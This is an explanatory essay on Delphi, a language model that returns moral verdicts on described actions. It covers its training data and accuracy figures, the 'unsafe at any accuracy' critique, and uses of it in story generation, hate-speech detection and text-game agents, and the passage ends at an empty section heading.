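# How the Builders of Delphi and Similar Models Defended Teaching Machines Morality

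## What Delphi was and what its critics said

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict on it, usually in two or three words, such as "it's wrong", "it's okay" or "you shouldn't". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington released it in October 2021, with a public website where anyone could type in a situation and read the answer. In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented the model as a contribution to machine ethics, the field that studies how to give computers some ability to handle moral questions. Much of the earlier work in that field had started from general rules that people wrote in advance. Delphi's builders instead trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments on everyday conduct, such as changing plans, turning down a trip or running a blender at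 five in the morning.

The release drew wide press coverage and a good deal of criticism, much of it about particular bad answers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, that no model of this kind would be safe, however accurate it became. The builders defended the project in a rewritten paper, in public statements and in later systems. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the defense in a January 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

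Delphi's answers about killing a bear best show what the model does. For "killing a bear", it returns "it's wrong". For "killing a bear to save your child", it returns "it's okay", and for "killing a bear to please your child", "it's bad". The three inputs share most of their words, and a program that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would have trouble with them, since "save" and "please" are both pleasant. Delphi also does not excuse everything done to save a child. For "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child", it returns "it's wrong".

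Jiang and colleagues chose such cases because they thought context was the hard part of the problem. They observed that "Thou shalt not kill" is easy to state, but people make exceptions for self-defense and for mosquitoes, and nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand. In their revised paper, they also reported a limit of Delphi. Its verdict correctly stayed the same when they described the bear as cute, but went wrong when they described it as ugly.

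### How the researchers built it

The builders started from T5-11B, an existing Google model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It takes text as input and produces text as output. Its general training had given it a command of English but no particular skill at moral questions.

Before Delphi, a team that included three of its builders retrained T5-11B on Rainbow, a collection of six datasets of common-sense questions, and named the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues used UNICORN as Delphi's base because a moral judgment often depends on knowing what an action will cause. In the journal article's example, whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin depends on a fact about electricity. In practice, the common-sense training contributed little. A version of Delphi trained directly from T5-11B scored within a fraction of a percentage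 point of the full model.

The decisive stage was training on the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of 1.7 million examples. The researchers used about 1.39 million of them for training and held back the rest for validation and testing. Training took roughly 72 hours on Google's specialized chips.

Talat and colleagues write out what such training presumably minimizes. Each example is a pair: a description of a situation, *s*, and a person's judgment of it, *j*. The model assigns a probability *p*(*j* | *s*) to every judgment it might output, and training adjusts the parameters to make this sum over all *N* examples as small as possible:

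−Σ log *p*(*jₙ* | *sₙ*)

A term in the sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the judgment the person made, so training pushes the model toward the recorded answers. Nothing in the formula is specific to morality. Talat and colleagues point out that, at best, the trained model will return about the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it.

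### What the Norm Bank holds

The researchers compiled the Norm Bank from five existing datasets. The judgments in all five came from crowdworkers paid per task through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

Social Chemistry is by far the largest source. Its short descriptions of situations come from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of simple stories. One of the forums is "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers wrote "rules of thumb" for each situation, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".

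Moral Stories builds on those rules. For a given rule, crowdworkers wrote a short narrative with a setting, an intention, one action that respects the rule, one that breaks it, and the consequences of each. ETHICS is a test of moral knowledge for language models. The Norm Bank takes only its short scenarios about everyday behavior, which were chosen to be uncontroversial and leave out topics like mercy killing and capital punishment. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts that crowdworkers marked as offensive or harmless, and Delphi's builders included it to counter racist and sexist patterns in the rest of the data. Scruples supplies pairs of actions, with a crowdworker's choice of the less ethical one in each pair.

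| Source | Mode | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | free-form | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry | yes/no | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | free-form | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | free-form | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | free-form | 20,948 |
| Scruples | relative | 28,296 |
| Total | | 1,670,620 |

The modes are the kinds of question the model can take. In free-form mode, a user enters an action or a question about one, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad or "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the individual) and a short phrase like "it's rude". In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement that already contains a judgment, and Delphi returns agreement or disagreement, such as "no, women can" for "women cannot be scientists". Relative mode takes two actions and picks the more acceptable one. The public website later dropped this mode, and the revised paper moved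 it to an appendix on the grounds that comparing actions was not Delphi's intended use.

The researchers used templates to rewrite each source item for these modes. For example, one Social Chemistry rule is that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason, and the situation behind it is someone's annoyance at a sudden change of plans. The researchers separated the action ("change plans if there's a good reason") from the judgment ("it's okay"). They used the action as one input and rephrased it as a question for a second: "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" They then made two more inputs by adding the situation to each. All four inputs have the same answer, "it's okay".

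For yes/no mode, Delphi's builders kept each whole rule and added a reversed version. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" was paired with the answer "yes, it's ok", and its reversal, "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", was paired with "no, it's ok". The templates did not always produce good English. For example, one ETHICS scenario became "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?"

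The figure of 1.7 million counts training examples. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the Norm Bank draws about 1.45 million examples from it, or roughly five per rule. The number of separate human judgments behind Delphi is therefore several times smaller than 1.7 million. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, crowdworkers supplied only a label, and the researchers took the verdict's wording from a list they had written by hand.

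The attached situations affected what the model learned. In one experiment, the researchers trained one smaller model only on bare actions, about 7 percent of the training data, and another on a random 1 percent that mixed bare actions with actions in context. The second model did better, although it was trained on far fewer examples. That result helps to explain the bear example, because the training data had many cases in which an added phrase changed the verdict.

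The Norm Bank covers manners, hygiene and prudence as well as cruelty and theft, and the model returns "disgusting" for cleaning a toilet bowl with a wedding dress. Jiang and colleagues defend this broad view of morality in the journal article by citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions.

### Two pairs of terms

The builders described their approach as bottom-up and descriptive, and most of the later argument uses these terms. A bottom-up method learns moral patterns from many judgments of particular cases. A top-down method starts with general principles and applies them to cases. Examples include Kant's categorical imperative, the Golden Rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

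A descriptive statement reports what people believe to be right or wrong, while a prescriptive one says what is right or wrong, or what someone ought to do. In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues classify "People think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive. Philosophers often say "normative" instead of "prescriptive", as do the critics.

Jiang and colleagues contrast bottom-up, descriptive work with top-down, prescriptive work. This combines two separate distinctions. "Bottom-up" and "top-down" refer to where the moral content comes from, while "descriptive" and "prescriptive" refer to whether the output is a report of moral views or an instruction about how to act. A legislature that copied the results of an opinion poll into law would be working bottom-up but producing a prescription. So how the builders gathered Delphi's data does not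 by itself determine whether "it's wrong" is a description or a prescription when the model outputs it.

### The order of the exchange

The first Delphi paper appeared on 14 October 2021. All ten authors worked at the Allen Institute or in computer science at the University of Washington. Talat and colleagues, from several universities and Facebook's AI research laboratory, posted a response on 7 November. They complained, among other things, that the Delphi paper gave almost exclusively the views of computer scientists on a subject with its own long history of scholarship.

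The revised Delphi paper came out on 12 July 2022, during the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), where the critics published their finished paper. The new version had a philosopher among its authors, Regina Rini of York University in Canada. It tied the project to a method John Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding the common patterns in people's moral judgments. It also included a section replying to counterarguments, and that section cites the November response.

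Some of the wording also changed. In 2021 the stated aim was to assess how well language models could "make moral decisions", a phrase that Talat and colleagues quote on their first page. The 2022 version changed this to "predict moral judgments". The journal article, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted in December 2024 and published in January 2025, narrowed the claim again, to predicting "the moral judgements of US participants". The critics were responding to the 2021 text, and some of what they attacked is no longer in the versions that answer them.

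### The charges

Talat and colleagues treat Delphi as the most prominent verdict-giving model, meaning one trained to output a moral judgment on whatever situation a user describes. They call such models "unsafe at any accuracy", after Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Some of their complaints concern details of the data. For instance, they ask in what sense it is morally bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, as one of Delphi's answers implies. But their main criticisms would apply even if the model always matched the crowd's judgments.

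Delphi's critics argue first that its verdicts are prescriptive. To call an action wrong is to say how people ought to behave, so a model that produces such judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its builders intended.

The critics also argued that averaging a crowd's opinions does not produce ethics. Averaging many guesses at an ox's weight works because the weight can be measured, but moral questions have no measurable answer. Majorities have held views that later generations found appalling. A society also revises its ethics through open disagreement, which a model trained on past answers leaves out.

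Short texts also omit context. The phrase "stealing money if you are bored" does not specify who is acting or in what circumstances, and it may be impossible to know in advance which missing facts would matter. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

Critics argued that the model spreads responsibility so widely that no person or company clearly holds it. The crowdworkers can answer for the judgments they made, but they neither know about nor control the new verdicts the model produces from them. The model cannot be held accountable for anything. Someone harmed by an automated moral decision would have little means of contesting it.

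Talat and colleagues' last main objection is that the project assumes a future that is not inevitable, in which machines make moral decisions that people make now. They would prefer models that assist human decision-makers and have safety measures built in directly. They note that a seat belt prevents injuries without any understanding of ethics.

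## The argument that machines already make moral decisions

Talat and colleagues objected that machines need not take over moral decisions that people make now. Delphi's builders held that machines had already begun making such decisions, and that this was a reason to teach them morality. The argument appears in the introduction of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in its revised form of July 2022, and again in the 2025 journal article. It has four steps:

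1. AI systems in use today already make choices with moral implications.
2. Regulation and human supervision cannot fully control these systems, because of their speed, scale and complexity.
3. Language models that nobody has taught morality show poor moral judgment.
4. Developers should therefore teach AI systems moral judgment explicitly.

In 2022 the builders cited résumé screening and self-driving vehicles as examples of machines already making moral decisions. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had put chatbots first among their examples, arguing that millions of people already use chatbots' answers to help them make decisions.

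### Moral consequences and moral judgment

The phrase "moral decision" can mean a choice that helps or harms someone, or a choice reached by weighing right and wrong. A program that screens résumés makes choices that matter a great deal to the applicants, but it typically does so by comparing them with people the company hired before, without making a moral judgment.

It is easy to confuse making a moral choice with making a choice that affects people's welfare. In Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies writes that more and more AIs "have to make moral choices of their own", then weakens this to "choices that have significant consequences for human welfare". His examples include loan decisions and bank software that blocks a credit card by mistake. AIs do make choices with such consequences, but the argument for teaching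 machines morality needs something closer to his first claim, that they make moral choices.

Three years before Delphi, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguished being in a morally charged situation from being delegated a moral role. They illustrate the difference with Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is at risk of a heart attack. Lives may depend on the estimate, but Corti passes it to the operator, who decides what to do and remains responsible. They also mention therapy dogs in homes for the elderly. Trainers make sure the dog is safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

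Résumé screening looks like a poor example once we make this distinction. Delphi judges one described action at a time, and a single rejected application usually gives it nothing to object to. The unfairness tends to show only across many applicants, where an auditor can find it by comparing acceptance rates. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2018 Reuters story about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it showed bias against women.

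Chatbots are a better example because they take questions on any subject, including what someone ought to do, and their answers may influence the person who asked. The builders cite a case in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, told a ten-year-old to touch a penny to an exposed plug socket. Programmers could block that suggestion, but they could not list every harmful suggestion in advance, so an assistant needs some general ability to recognize bad advice. That ability may not need to be a moral one, since a safety rule against suggesting anything likely to injure the user would have covered this case.

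Even where a system would benefit from moral guidance, a verdict like Delphi's may not provide it. Davies entered "getting a fecal transplant", an effective treatment for some diseases, and Delphi returned "It's disgusting". For "Do something disgusting", it returned "It's wrong". Many people would call the procedure disgusting, but a medical chatbot that combined the two answers would steer patients away from a useful treatment.

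### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote about artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that can reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. Delphi only partly fits this definition, because it returns verdicts but takes no action. Still, its builders' argument resembles three of the reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins collected from earlier work in machine ethics: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, and that modern systems are too complex for engineers to foresee every situation.

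On harm, they answer that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safe. Lawn mowers have guards, elevator doors have sensors, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centers. On complexity, they argue similarly that the designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this worries nobody because the program only plays Go.

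Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject several other reasons for building moral machines. Some machine ethicists hoped that such machines would prevent misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply with the case of a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyzer in her car will not let it start. The rule against drunk driving is sound, but enforcing it here leaves her in danger. Others hoped that building moral machines would improve our understanding of human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because people do not reason by applying ethical theories. That objection only partly applies to Delphi, which learned from people's judgments of cases.

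They conclude that policy makers should place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but that academics could go on studying them. Even on this strict view, the Delphi research could have gone ahead, although a company could not have used it to sell a robot said to have such skills.

Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), though they did not all agree. Fabio Fossa gave perhaps the most direct answer to the Corti example. In his view, Corti only supports a human operator, so it is not autonomous and proves little about machines that are. He argued that if a task requires moral judgment when a person does it, automating the whole task also hands the moral role to the machine. With driving, for example, society can ban self-driving cars, build them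 with no sensitivity to moral considerations, or build some sensitivity in, and he preferred the last option.

Fossa also argued that a safe machine can still act wrongly. He imagined a robot caregiver whose patient is weak but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. The robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. Many people would say she has been wronged, even though nothing unsafe has happened.

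Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, turn this kind of example into a general test. They describe three situations in which safety is not enough:

- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

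A machine needs moral judgment of its own only if there is also some reason not to leave the decision to a person. A car braking in an emergency, for example, has no time to consult anyone. Formosa and Ryan agree with the critics that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they object to treating every machine the same way.

The examples on both sides fit this middle position better than they fit any rule for all machines, but the position gives Delphi only limited support. A car in an emergency has sensor readings and a fraction of a second to act, so a model that reads a sentence and returns "it's wrong" can't help it. Engineers and lawmakers would have to settle the car's priorities beforehand. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, defends artificial moral agents but thinks the law should decide such dilemmas and the car should simply comply. In his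 view, robots will need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move freely in the world.

Erica Neely's reply comes closest to the builders' concern. She argued that a general-purpose system will encounter many situations, some of them morally significant, and that a person cannot step in every time. She was writing about future machines, but chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, so it is hard to restrict them to certain settings, as the critics advise, without losing much of their usefulness.

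The machine ethicist Alan Winfield agreed with the critics that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable, and he noted that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. His fellow machine ethicists Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson said that by inevitability they had meant only that people were building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They recommended keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics.

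### Regulation and human supervision

Jiang and colleagues call regulation and human supervision "incomplete", which is hard to dispute because no safeguard catches everything. But they offer no case in which supervision failed and a moral model would have succeeded. If existing measures are incomplete, something more would be useful, and more frequent audits or a ban on certain uses could also help.

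How well people can supervise a system depends on the task. An employer who uses software to rank applicants can have someone read the applications before rejecting anyone, because a day's delay does little harm. But Ben Byford, in his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, cites research suggesting that passengers in a self-driving car will not stay alert, so it may be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice. With chatbots, a company cannot have its staff read every answer before a user sees it, but it can test the model before release and check samples afterwards.

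A moral model would also need supervision, and its speed and scale would make that difficult, as they do for other AI systems. Delphi's best-known accuracy figure, 92.8 percent, means about 7 wrong answers in every 100. According to Jiang and colleagues, Delphi's public website had received over four million queries by July 2022. At that error rate, about 290,000 of the answers would have been wrong. The true number may well be higher, because visitors asked about subjects that the Norm Bank hardly covered.

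### What the accuracy figures compare

The builders' main evidence that untaught models judge badly is a comparison between Delphi and OpenAI's general language models. They tested the models on Norm Bank items they had kept out of training. For Delphi and GPT-3, they drew 1,000 of these items and asked three crowdworkers whether each answer was plausible, then took the majority view.

| Model | Training | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Points behind Delphi |
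|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | predicting text | none | 60.2% | 32.6 |
| GPT-3 | predicting text | 30 | 82.8% | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | predicting text, then human feedback | none | 79.4% | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 | predicting text, then human feedback | none | 79.5% | 13.3 |
| Delphi | predicting text, then common-sense questions, then the Norm Bank | none | 92.8% | – |

In the introduction to the journal article, Jiang and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models scored between 60.2 and 79.5 percent. They take this to show that developers need to teach AI systems explicitly, "with moral textbooks". The range leaves out GPT-3's best score, which they report later in the article. When the researchers put 30 worked examples before the question, GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 percent, closing about 69 percent of the gap to Delphi's 92.8 percent.

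Thirty examples can show a model that the expected answer to a phrase like "ignoring a phone call" is a short verdict like "it's rude", but they can hardly teach it what people think about lying, theft and noise. Much of GPT-3's low score may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the answer format and labels. The examples may also have given GPT-3 some idea of which conduct crowdworkers consider acceptable. Still, GPT-3 with examples did better than GPT-4 without them, which would be strange if the test mainly measured moral understanding.

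Delphi's own training results support the same conclusion. With only 0.1 percent of the training examples, or roughly 1,400, the model reached 86.9 percent. The full set, with nearly 1.4 million more examples, raised this by 6.3 points to 93.2 percent in the same experiment. That improvement supports the builders' view that dedicated training helps. But most of the model's ability seems to have come from its earlier training, and a small set of examples was enough to bring it out.

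The test also favored Delphi. Its items came from the same datasets as the training examples, and the researchers had rewritten both with the same templates. Unlike the other models, Delphi had trained on well over a million items in this style. An answer marked wrong could also be morally defensible, because the Norm Bank mostly records the views of educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

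The builders also ran one test outside the Norm Bank, using 259 new situations they wrote by adding context to simple actions. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 points higher than GPT-3's. When the added context changed the crowdworkers' judgment, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 percent of cases it moved by the same amount. This is better evidence for Delphi because the model could not rely on having seen similar items from the same source, but the builders chose the situations themselves. They also write that small changes of context "stump" GPT-4, but the comparison they report for these situations is with GPT-3.

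### Whether current models are untaught

If a model is not deliberately taught morality, the weaker claim is that the moral tendencies it picks up anyway are unreliable. The stronger claim is that it has no moral sense at all. The 2022 paper at times makes the stronger claim, as when it describes current AI systems as "fundamentally oblivious to human values, norms, and ethics".

Other researchers who shared the builders' interest in machine ethics had reason to prefer the weaker form of the argument. The journal article cites a 2022 study by Schramowski and colleagues to support the claim that models learn some moral sense from text alone. If so, a model is not neutral just because its developer chose not to teach it morality. This supports the builders' case for paying attention to what models learn, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that untaught models are oblivious to morality.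 Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the ETHICS dataset, likewise treated moral knowledge as something researchers could measure and improve in language models.

The builders' claim became much narrower over time. According to Nautilus, the first Delphi paper gave GPT-3 a score of 52.3 percent and concluded that "massive scale alone does not endow pre-trained neural language models with human values". By 2025, they concluded that scale and general alignment together do not enable models to "fully predict human moral judgement". The figures support the later claim better.

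"General alignment" here includes training on human preferences. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 to predict text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it added a stage in which people rated or compared the model's answers, and it trained the model to favor the kind they preferred. Raters tend to mark down cruel, dishonest or dangerous answers, so preference training is a form of moral teaching, even if nobody gives the model a list of verdicts on everyday conduct.

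This makes GPT-4's 79.5 percent a poor measure of what an untaught model can do. GPT-3's 82.8 percent is more informative, since that model had only text training and 30 examples. The rise from 60.2 percent for GPT-3 to 79.4 percent for GPT-3.5, both without examples, is harder to interpret, because preference training also makes a model better at answering in the form the user expects, and that alone could account for much of the improvement.

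It also changes what "explicitly" means in the builders' conclusion. Companies that train chatbots on human preferences or written principles already teach them something about right and wrong, without a separate model that returns verdicts. Explicit teaching does not guarantee good defaults, however. Davies found that even after its training, Delphi rated it acceptable to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing.

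Developers have released several generations of models since GPT-4 came out in 2023. "Untaught" is the wrong word for the chatbots people now use, and "lacking moral sense" was already a doubtful description of GPT-3. It is still unclear whether a current model would fall short of one with dedicated moral training. To find out, researchers would need to give both models the same number of examples and test them on everyday situations from outside the Norm Bank, using judges who did not help produce the training data.

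## The claim that a moral model improves other AI systems

Delphi's builders also argued that the model could improve other AI systems even if nobody should take its advice. In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues propose building Delphi into other programs, which have flaws of their own. For example, it might alert a human supervisor when someone tries to use an AI system to call for violence. They add that people should decide when automated systems rely on Delphi.

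Under this defense, a moral model has to meet a lower standard than an adviser would. It only has to improve the larger system, so it can be useful even if it makes mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on what the larger system does. A wrong score does little damage when a program is choosing a sentence for a story, but more when a social media company uses the score to delete someone's post.

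Some researchers have used Delphi's verdicts to help choose what another model writes or does. Others have retrained Delphi for a new task, after which it no longer returns moral verdicts. Success with a retrained Delphi suggests that training on the Norm Bank prepares a model well for related tasks, but it is weaker evidence on whether anyone needs a model that gives moral verdicts.

### Choosing sentences for a story

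The story experiment used Delphi's verdicts directly. The researchers took GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and trained it on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories by crowdworkers. They then gave it the first sentences of 100 stories it had not trained on. The program wrote the other four sentences one at a time:

1. GPT-2 proposes five possible next sentences.
2. Delphi reads the story so far with each proposed sentence added, and scores how morally positive, neutral and negative the result is.
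3. The program subtracts the negative score from the positive one.
4. It keeps the sentence with the highest result. If several score above 0.999, it picks one of them at random, so that the stories vary.

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi-guided story generation with two standard ways of generating text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, and beam search keeps several likely sequences and picks the best. They also tried replacing Delphi with a sentiment classifier, a model that scores how positive a text sounds. The comparison with the sentiment classifier is the most important because a cheerful story may look like a moral one.

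Three people rated each story on its language, how well its characters fared, and how much it showed care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. These four concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Sanctity | Effect on characters | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 51.3 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
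| Sentiment classifier | 39.3 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 51.0 | 64.2 |
| Beam search | 28.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 | 33.7 | 38.8 | 63.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 32.7 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 55.0 |

Delphi's stories scored significantly higher than the sentiment classifier's on care, fairness and effect on characters. The differences in loyalty and sanctity were not statistically significant. Beam search was the strongest alternative on fairness, and Delphi's lead over it was not significant either. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues summarize the results as gains of 12.1 to 30.5 percent over the strongest baselines. The 12.1 percent gain is for sanctity and could be due to chance.

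In one sample story, which opens "Sandy is Louie's mother", beam search added that the two had been married for many years, and Delphi's version avoided this. In another, about a man called Craig who plays darts, beam search had him lose every match and quit, while Delphi's version had him win a tournament. Losing at darts is not immoral, so Delphi may partly be selecting happy endings, which also score well on one of the raters' measures. Describing wrongdoing in a story is also not wrong in itself, so a program that always keeps the most acceptable sentence would be a poor choice for writing crime fiction.

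### Retraining Delphi to detect hate speech

For hate speech, the researchers retrained Delphi and the two earlier models it is based on, UNICORN and T5-11B, on the same small number of labeled posts. Any advantage for Delphi should therefore come from its training on the Norm Bank.

One of the two datasets, Dynahate, has four rounds of increasing difficulty. In the first, people wrote posts designed to fool an existing hate-speech classifier. In the second, they altered those posts, and in the third they adapted hateful material from the internet. In the fourth, they looked for difficult examples about a particular social group. Jiang and colleagues trained one set of models on 100 posts from the first round, and another on 100 posts from each round. The F1 scores below fall when a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones.

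| Test posts | Delphi, round 1 training | Best other model, round 1 training | Delphi, training on all rounds | Best other model, training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| Round 2 | 71.1 | 67.1 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| Round 3 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Round 4 | 65.1 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

UNICORN scored slightly higher than Delphi on the kind of post Delphi had trained on, but Delphi led by 4.0 to 6.7 points on unfamiliar rounds. After the models were given 100 examples from every round, Delphi's lead on those rounds shrank, and it was no longer significant in the second round.

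The second dataset, Latent Hatred, contains Twitter posts from hate groups and their followers, and many of the posts are only indirectly hateful. After training on 100 of these posts, Delphi reached 71.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.1 percent for T5-11B. When the models had trained only on Dynahate's first round, Delphi scored 69.4 and UNICORN 68.5, but the difference was not significant.

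Jiang and colleagues argue that hate speech keeps changing, so a detector always faces new forms of it with few labeled examples. If so, the results on unfamiliar posts are the ones that matter, and Delphi did better on those. But Delphi had in effect already been trained on a similar task, through the Social Bias Frames posts in the Norm Bank, while UNICORN and T5-11B had not. To test whether training on judgments about noise, manners and lying also helped, the researchers would have needed to compare Delphi with a model trained on Social Bias Frames alone.

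### Transfer to ethical theories

The builders also retrained Delphi on the five tests in the ETHICS dataset, using 100 examples for each. Of the ETHICS material, the Norm Bank had included only short scenarios from the common-sense test. The other four tests cover justice, deontology (ethics based on duties), virtue and utilitarianism (judging actions by the well-being they produce).

Delphi did better than UNICORN and T5-11B on all five tests, and every difference was statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues report relative gains of 2.5 to 100.9 percent over the next-best model. The largest gain was on the deontology test, where Delphi scored 49.6 percent and UNICORN scored 24.7 percent. The smallest was on the utilitarianism test, where Delphi scored 84.9 percent and T5-11B scored 82.8 percent.

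The scoring makes the deontology gap look larger than it is. The test groups its questions in fours, with small changes of wording between them, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. If errors were independent, Delphi's score of 49.6 percent would mean it answered about 84 percent of individual questions correctly, and UNICORN's 24.7 percent would mean about 70 percent. Delphi is still clearly better than UNICORN, but it failed about half of the groups, and on a harder version of the test it passed only 31.0 percent.

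*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) compared Delphi with a model built from ethical theories. Three doctoral students in philosophy assessed the models' answers and found little difference in accuracy. They generally thought neither model was helpful, because neither gave reasons. Three students and 20 pairs of sentences are too few to settle much, but the students' complaint matters for the proposal that a moral model should alert a supervisor, because a supervisor who receives only "it's wrong" has to work out what the problem is.

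### Agents in text games

Two teams that each included some of Delphi's builders soon built on the model. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi to train a program to play text adventure games. Such games often reward bad behavior. In *Zork*, for instance, the player gains points by breaking into a house and stealing from it. The researchers tested their program on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 games in which earlier researchers had labeled actions as good or bad.

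Delphi was too large to consult at every move, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues used it beforehand, to train a much smaller model that suggests actions. That model learned from records of people and programs playing other games. Each recorded action counted for less in training if Delphi thought it was bad:

training loss = λ × (1 − *P*(bad)) × ordinary loss

Here *P*(bad) is Delphi's estimated probability that the action is bad in its context, and λ is a constant. If that probability is 0.9, the action has a tenth of its normal influence. A second model then learns which of the suggested actions earn the most points.

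Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that their agent behaved 25 percent less harmfully than the best earlier agent. This figure measures harm relative to progress in the game, since an agent that gets further has more chances to do harm. Without that adjustment, the harm score fell by about 15 percent, from 1.48 to 1.26. The new agent also completed slightly more of the games than any other agent tested, although its average completion was under 4 percent.

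The earlier agent already used a smaller morality model, trained on the everyday scenarios in ETHICS. A similar agent without a morality model had a harm score of 2.35, so the smaller model may have provided most of the benefit. The comparison is slightly unfair to Delphi because the Delphi agent learned from additional game records. When the researchers gave the earlier agent the same records, its harm score rose to 2.16. But the two agents also applied their morality models differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from Delphi.

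The researchers then gave the agent the games' own harm labels during training, and its harm score dropped to 0.45. Delphi's judgments were therefore much less useful than these labels. The labels were debatable, however, since crowdworkers who read excerpts agreed with them about whether an action was good or bad only 67 percent of the time.

### Chatbots that respond to harmful remarks

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tried a similar idea with chatbots, which tended to agree with whatever a user said. When someone wrote that they had seen a person overdose and told nobody, GPT-3 condoned it. The researchers collected about 58,000 conversations in which GPT-3 supplied the problematic remarks and crowdworkers wrote constructive replies. They used these conversations to train Canary, a model that labels how much caution a conversation needs and writes a relevant rule of thumb.

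This work tests whether a filter trained only for its task would do as well as one also trained on the Norm Bank. A version of T5 trained only for the conversation task chose the right label 73.4 percent of the time. The same model, when first trained on the Norm Bank, reached 77.1 percent, a gain of less than four points.

Some of that advantage may come from familiar material, because the conversations start from situations in Social Chemistry, ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, which are all sources of the Norm Bank. Familiarity with Social Chemistry alone was not enough, since earlier training on only that dataset gave no benefit, with a score of 73.1 percent. But the experiment does not separate the effect of familiarity with the other two datasets from that of general moral knowledge.

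Kim and colleagues also added Canary's rules to GPT-3's instructions in 600 conversations. Raters preferred the replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and for encouraging considerate behavior. With the rules, GPT-3 did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The raters' preference supports giving a chatbot relevant rules, but because the comparison was with no rules at all, it doesn't show that the model writing them needs training on the Norm Bank.

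Kim and colleagues kept the two models separate so that, when social norms change, developers can update the safety model without retraining the whole chatbot. This is perhaps the best argument for a moral component, and it would apply even if one model could do both jobs equally well.

A moral model used as a component still influences people. If Canary supplies the rule "You should look out for others", the chatbot may repeat it to the user, who then receives moral advice even though it comes through a different model. Developers decide in advance to use the component, as Delphi's builders wanted people to do, but it then affects each conversation without anyone reviewing its judgment.

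Mistakes may also be harder to notice. Visitors to Delphi's website could see that it treated remarks to Christians and Muslims differently, and complain. Someone reading a chatbot's reply cannot see the rule behind it or the replies another rule would have produced. This makes it harder to contest a decision, which was one of the critics' original concerns.

### Separate moral models since Delphi

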